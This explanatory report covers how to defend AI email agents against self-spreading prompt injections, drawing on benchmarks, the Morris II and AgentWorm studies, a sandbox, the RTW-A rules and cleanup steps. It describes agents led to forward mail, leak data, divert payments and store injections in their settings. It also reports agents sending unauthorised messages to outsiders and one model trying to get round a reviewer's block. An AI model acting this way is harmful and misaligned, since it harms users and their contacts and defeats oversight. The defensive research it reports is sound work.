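OpenAI was testing its own models with its own attacker, so outside tests are a useful check. The security company Gray Swan tried 1,810 attacks from its public contests on Astra, in coding and other tasks that involved tools. OpenAI reports an estimated success rate of 8.5% with up to 15 attempts per scenario, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Repeated attempts help an attacker, although a message spreading by itself may get only one attempt per mailbox.

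Other companies' models are also vulnerable. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor is an AI security company with a commercial interest in finding such weaknesses, but its result is consistent with Gray Swan's.

In September 2026 OpenAI launched dots, agents that keep working in the background and can handle a user's email. In the most relevant test, run before the launch, OpenAI gave dots 100 simulated mailboxes. Each held 500 emails, including 166 attacks written by a version of GPT-Red. The attacks used realistic sender names and tried to get the agent to forward mail, disclose private information or divert payments. None of the 16,600 attack emails succeeded.

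If each email counts as a separate trial, the true failure rate is probably below about 0.02%. But emails in the same mailbox aren't independent, because an agent that has already spotted suspicious messages may treat later ones more warily. If each mailbox counts as one trial, up to 3% of mailboxes could fail. OpenAI partly addressed this with a second test, in which GPT-Red repeatedly revised one email and each version went to an agent that had not seen the others. None of the 2,638 attempts succeeded.

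Human testers found some weaknesses, mostly in how dots handled sensitive information and asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed its instructions and says this fixed the problems in the scenarios it tested. The remaining attacks usually needed a lot of preparation, and either a very permissive user or several services working together. These aren't the newest models, since OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November.

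Scanning incoming mail for injections before the agent reads it seems less promising. OpenAI argues that such scanners usually miss well-developed attacks, because recognising them is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. One attack email that outside researchers reported to OpenAI in 2025 looked like an ordinary follow-up about staff changes and worked in half of the tests. A scanner can still easily catch crude or familiar messages, including copies of one that a company has already found.

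### Separating reading from sending

An agent that can't send mail can't pass a message on, even if the message completely misleads it. Zha and Wang tested this on one of the three agent frameworks they studied by switching off its permissions one at a time.

| Permissions | Did the message survive in the agent's files? | Did it spread? |
|---|---|---|
| File writing and messaging | Yes | Yes |
| File writing only | Yes | No |
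| Messaging only | No | Yes |
| Neither | No | No |

Whether the message spread depended only on whether the agent could send messages. But an assistant that can't send messages is of limited use, so a company might have one agent read incoming messages and another send outgoing ones, and let the two exchange only a few fixed details, such as a date and a yes or no.

That is enough for booking meetings but not for answering a long complaint, because the sending agent needs the complaint's contents to reply. Zha and Wang's test supports removing the ability to send messages, but it didn't involve two agents, so the case for splitting the work between them rests mostly on reasoning.

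### Would a worm throttle suit a mail assistant?

In 2002 Matthew Williamson, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard, proposed slowing worms down instead of trying to recognise them. A normal computer mostly contacts machines it has contacted recently, while a network worm tries to reach as many new ones as it can, and his throttle relied on this difference.

The computer keeps a short list of recent contacts, five in Williamson's basic design. Connections to machines on the list go through immediately. Any other connection joins a queue, and the throttle releases one new contact per second. Most users would hardly notice the delay. A worm like Nimda, which tried hundreds of machines per second, would be limited to one new machine per second, and its rapidly growing queue would show that something was wrong.

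A mail version would need to keep a longer list of past recipients and release messages to new ones much more slowly, because one new recipient per second still allows 3,600 an hour. Suppose Harold's assistant can write freely to anyone he has written to in the past three months, but to only one new person every ten minutes. If Harold asks it to invite 400 customers he hasn't written to in that time, the last invitation goes out almost three days later. An agent that answers a public enquiries address writes to strangers all day, so it would never clear its queue.

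Williamson's original throttle might not delay the harmful message. If the assistant passes it on in replies to Harold's usual colleagues, every recipient is already on the throttle's list. A post to the all-staff mailing list also counts as one familiar address, although it reaches 400 people. The throttle suits a mail assistant badly because it would delay much legitimate work and miss two of the most likely ways for a message to spread.

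Some changes would help:

- The throttle could count the members of a mailing list as separate recipients.
- It could give an enquiries agent a higher allowance than a personal assistant, based on what each normally sends.
- It could count how many people receive the same passage of text, whoever they are. Twenty different replies in a morning are normal for a busy assistant, but twenty replies containing the same unusual paragraph are not.

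The last rule would need to exempt company signatures and legal notices. It might also fail to catch a message that agents reword each time they pass it on.

Slowing the rate at which an agent contacts new people helps only if someone stops the spread in the meantime. With the compliant agents in the earlier example, a message keeps spreading if each victim's agent writes to about 11 people. A limit of one new recipient an hour holds each agent to eight if the company finds the problem within a working day, but allows 48 if nobody notices for two days. A fixed limit on the total number of recipients would work without a quick discovery, though the assistant would need permission to continue once it reached the limit. These figures are calculated, and none of the agent experiments tested either kind of limit.

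### Asking a person first

Approval before sending always slows a harmful message, but stops it only if the person notices something wrong.

OpenAI tested an approval policy in simulated office applications, giving agents ambiguous tasks with or without a list of actions that needed the user's approval. With the policy, the share of tests in which GPT-5.6 Sol sent unauthorised messages to outsiders fell from 12.9% to 8.4%. For GPT-6 Astra, it fell from 1.7% to 1.4%. These tests measured how often agents overstepped on their own, without a message from an attacker. Because the policy is only an instruction to the model, a misled agent might not ask for approval. A mail server that holds certain messages until the user approves them doesn't depend on the agent asking.

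Approvals can take up a lot of the user's time. Zhang and colleagues found a complaint from someone who spent 20 to 30 minutes a day on approvals for an OpenClaw agent, then gave up and chose a less secure setting. This is one person's experience, but the amount of time is plausible. If an assistant sends 60 messages a day and the user spends 20 seconds approving each one, approvals take 20 minutes, and the user could have written some of the replies in that time.

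People who approve 60 harmless messages a day will probably also approve the harmful one. The best remedy is to ask for approval less often and give more information each time. An assistant that needed approval only for new recipients and mailing lists might ask five times a day. It could then point out what is unusual about a message instead of just asking "Allow this email?" For example, it could tell the user that the message will reach 400 people and repeats a passage from the caterer's email.

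However, this rule would let an agent send a harmful reply to a familiar colleague without approval, so the rule works best alongside a check for copied text.

A second model can take over some of the decisions. In OpenAI's auto-review system, a separate model checks certain actions and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. For dots, OpenAI tested the reviewer on records of agents' work that it had edited to include forbidden actions, with 30 examples in each of six categories. The reviewer generally did well, but somewhat less well when it was unclear whether the user had authorised the action, as with the caterer's menu.

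A block also has to hold when the agent keeps trying to finish its task. In a separate test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the reviewer's refusal in 5% of runs, usually by repeating a similar action, while GPT-6 Astra never tried. None of these tests measured how often a person approves a harmful message without noticing the harm, which matters most for approval as a defence.

### Catching the copy on its way out

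A self-replicating message has to appear in what the agent writes, so Cohen and colleagues, who created Morris II, built a detector that looks for copied text. Before an email goes out, the detector compares the draft with each email the assistant used as background, measuring how many words and phrases they share and in what order. If the overlap is suspiciously large, it warns the user, who decides whether to send the draft. The detector needs no second language model, so it adds little delay or cost.

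The researchers produced 10,000 drafts from Enron emails, half of them containing a copied injection. They trained the detector on 70% of the drafts and tested it on the rest, where it caught every copy and wrongly flagged 1.5% of the harmless drafts.

That result slightly overstates the detector's performance, because the researchers adjusted its sensitivity to reach perfect detection. At the standard setting it also caught every copy, but it flagged 2.8% of harmless drafts. The copied injections in this test also all had the same text. In further tests, the detector worked well on other injections but less well on a different collection of emails, Hillary Clinton's. On those emails, it ranked a harmful draft above a harmless one between 79% and 97% of the time, depending on how it measured overlap.

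Even a false-alarm rate of 1.5% is high when real attacks are rare. If one draft in 10,000 contained a harmful copy, the detector would raise about 150 false alarms for each harmful draft. A user who sends 66 emails a day would see about one false alarm a day, which is tolerable, but the user might soon learn to dismiss the warnings.

Ordinary quoting is also a problem for the detector, because many mail programs put the original message under every reply. The detector would have to ignore quoted text or flag most replies. If it ignored quoted text, it would miss the kind of copying in OpenAI's email example, where the agent quoted the whole message. Rewording could also reduce the overlap. Cohen and colleagues did not test the detector against attackers who know how it works, and they present it as a way to make attacks harder, not impossible.

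They also considered having the assistant store only mail from senders on an approved list. This would block a stranger's first message, but it would leave the assistant with less background for its replies. It would do little at the second hop, when the message comes from a real colleague.

### Keeping the message out of the agent's files

Some harmful messages persist by causing the agent to save them in its own settings or memory. The AgentWorm attack on OpenClaw did this. Zhang and colleagues tested three kinds of defence against it, with 180 trials for each version.

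Written warnings helped least. The researchers took security rules that OpenClaw users had published and added them to the agents' standing instructions. General advice to be careful reduced the attack's success rate from 65% to 55%. Telling the agent to treat outside messages as information, not instructions, brought it to 53%. Rules that specifically forbade changes to the settings files brought it to 37%. The remaining attacks succeeded mainly because the agent found the rule and the harmful text in the same file, gave them equal authority and followed whichever was more specific.

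Restricting the commands that an agent could run on its computer stopped the harmful action in every trial, so the overall success rate fell to zero. But the agents still stored the message 75% of the time and passed it on 70% of the time, almost as often as before. An owner who checked only for damage would not have noticed that an agent was spreading the message.

The third defence was a sandbox, a sealed-off area where the agent's tools run. The agent can change files there, but the changes never reach the real settings and disappear when the session ends. With the sandbox on, the attack failed in every trial with every model. The sandbox doesn't rely on the model to recognise the attack, so a more persuasive message would not have done better.

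The sandbox stopped this attack completely because the attack needed the settings file. A message that an assistant quotes in its next reply doesn't need to survive a restart, and in Zha and Wang's test, the message still spread when the agent could not write files. A sandbox is therefore strong protection against stored messages that keep spreading for weeks, but it may not stop one that is only quoted in the next reply. It would presumably also discard changes the user wanted to keep, unless there was another way to save them.

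Hardly anyone seems to use the sandbox. Zhang and colleagues examined 82 readable OpenClaw configuration files that people had put on GitHub, a site for sharing code. None had the sandbox on and only three restricted commands, although 51 required a login to reach the agent. Only 14 of the files came from active deployments, so as many as 23% of deployments like these could have the sandbox on without one appearing in the sample. People who publish their settings may also differ from those who don't. Still, many owners had protected the agent against intruders but not against harmful messages.

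Zha and Wang proposed a broader defence, called RTW-A, in their May 2026 study of several frameworks. It tracks which material might come from an attacker and applies four rules:

- The agent can't change the settings files that it loads at the start of a session.
- If possibly harmful text has gone into an ordinary file, the agent can't load that file again while it still has the power to take risky actions.
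- Only short entries in a fixed format can enter its long-term memory, after a check.
- Once the agent has read untrusted text from outside, it loses the power to send messages, run commands or save lasting changes until something outside the model clears it.

Zha and Wang prove that these rules prevent a harmful message from entering a file, returning to the agent and then causing a risky action. They show that the software does not load a message that comes back through a file, and that the agent can read a message that arrives directly from outside but can't act on it. The proof assumes that the software checks every read and always correctly tracks what is untrusted, which is hard to do in a product with dozens of connections.

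In tests on one framework, the rules blocked every attack the researchers had demonstrated. Zha and Wang say that ordinary work continued, but they don't report the number of trials or any measurements of delays or wrongly blocked actions. The fourth rule is the most likely to cause trouble in a mailbox. Almost every email to Harold is untrusted text from outside, and the agent has to read it before sending a reply. Applied strictly, the rule would require Harold to approve nearly every reply, which would be tiring. RTW-A seems better suited to agents that read a lot but seldom send messages.

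### Cleaning up after an outbreak

Suppose the caterer's email also told each assistant to repeat its request, and by noon 30 assistants have done so. The company first has to stop them from sending mail, which it can do by withdrawing only that permission, so that people can still use their assistants to search and summarise mail. The mail provider should enforce this because a misled agent might not cooperate. There is some evidence that current agents would. In OpenAI's tests of dots, the agents adjusted correctly in all 17 cases where their permissions explicitly changed partway through a task.

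Next the company has to find the affected messages. Searching every mailbox for the caterer's exact words would find quoted copies but miss reworded ones. To find those, an investigator can start with Harold's assistant, use sending records to list everyone it wrote to after it read the caterer's email, then check what those people's assistants sent. The investigator also has to examine saved files and memory, where an injection can outlast the email that brought it in, as ZombieAgent's could. Agents that seem to be behaving normally need checking too, because they could be carriers like those in the AgentWorm tests.

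Cleaning agents without fixing the weakness may not stop the spread. Zhang and colleagues projected the spread among 40,000 OpenClaw agents, assuming that cleaned agents could pick up the message again. If owners cleaned 5% of affected agents in each round of contact, about 95% to 97% of all agents would still end up affected. If they cleaned half in each round, 37% to 58% would.

For the most resistant model, each affected agent led to two more per round, so the number affected could triple each round. Owners would have to clean two-thirds of the affected agents every round to keep the number steady, or about 81% for the least resistant model. The projection exaggerates how freely agents mix, but its main point is sound. Before declaring an agent clean, a company should update the model, delete the harmful messages or keep sending switched off. Otherwise, the agent may read the same message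 again the next morning.

Warnings about the Klez worm often went to people whose computers were clean, because the worm faked the sender's address. An agent sends from a real address, so if Harold's assistant spreads a harmful message, a warning to Harold reaches the right person. Everyone his assistant sent it to also needs a warning, including people at other companies, whose own agents may not have read the message yet.

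The warning shouldn't quote the harmful text, because the recipients' agents will read the warning too. It should also come through a channel that people can check, such as the company's own security page or a phone call. In the Discord study, the agent Ash sent an invented warning to its whole contact list, so an urgent message asking everyone to alert their colleagues is itself suspicious. None of the studies tested this kind of recovery from start to finish.

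### Tests and reasoning

The evidence is strongest for measures that protect the agent itself and weakest for those that limit whom it writes to.

| Measure | What supports it | Main cost or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training against injections | Large tests, mostly by OpenAI on its own models | Some attacks still succeed |
| Sandbox | 180 trials on OpenClaw, all blocked | May not stop a message that needs no saved file |
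| RTW-A | Tests on one framework, and a proof with conditions | No measured effect on everyday mail |
| Copy detector | Tests on two collections of emails | False alarms, and no test against a determined attacker |
| Separate reading and sending agents | Reasoning, and one test of removing the power to send | Suits only simple replies |
| Human approval | Tests of whether agents ask, not of whether people notice | Time and fatigue |
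| Throttles and recipient limits | Reasoning and calculation for AI agents | Delays to legitimate bulk mail |
| Withdrawing access, tracing and warning | Reasoning, a small test of changed permissions and a projection | Interrupted work |

A company could reasonably start with a resistant model, a sandbox where the agent runs on its own machines, and required approval for messages to mailing lists and large groups of new recipients. The first two have good test results, and the third seldom interrupts work because such messages are rare. Ordinary replies to colleagues can still spread a harmful message, and a company can't restrict them much without defeating the purpose of the assistant. For those replies, the company depends mostly on the model's resistance, with a copy detector as a backup.
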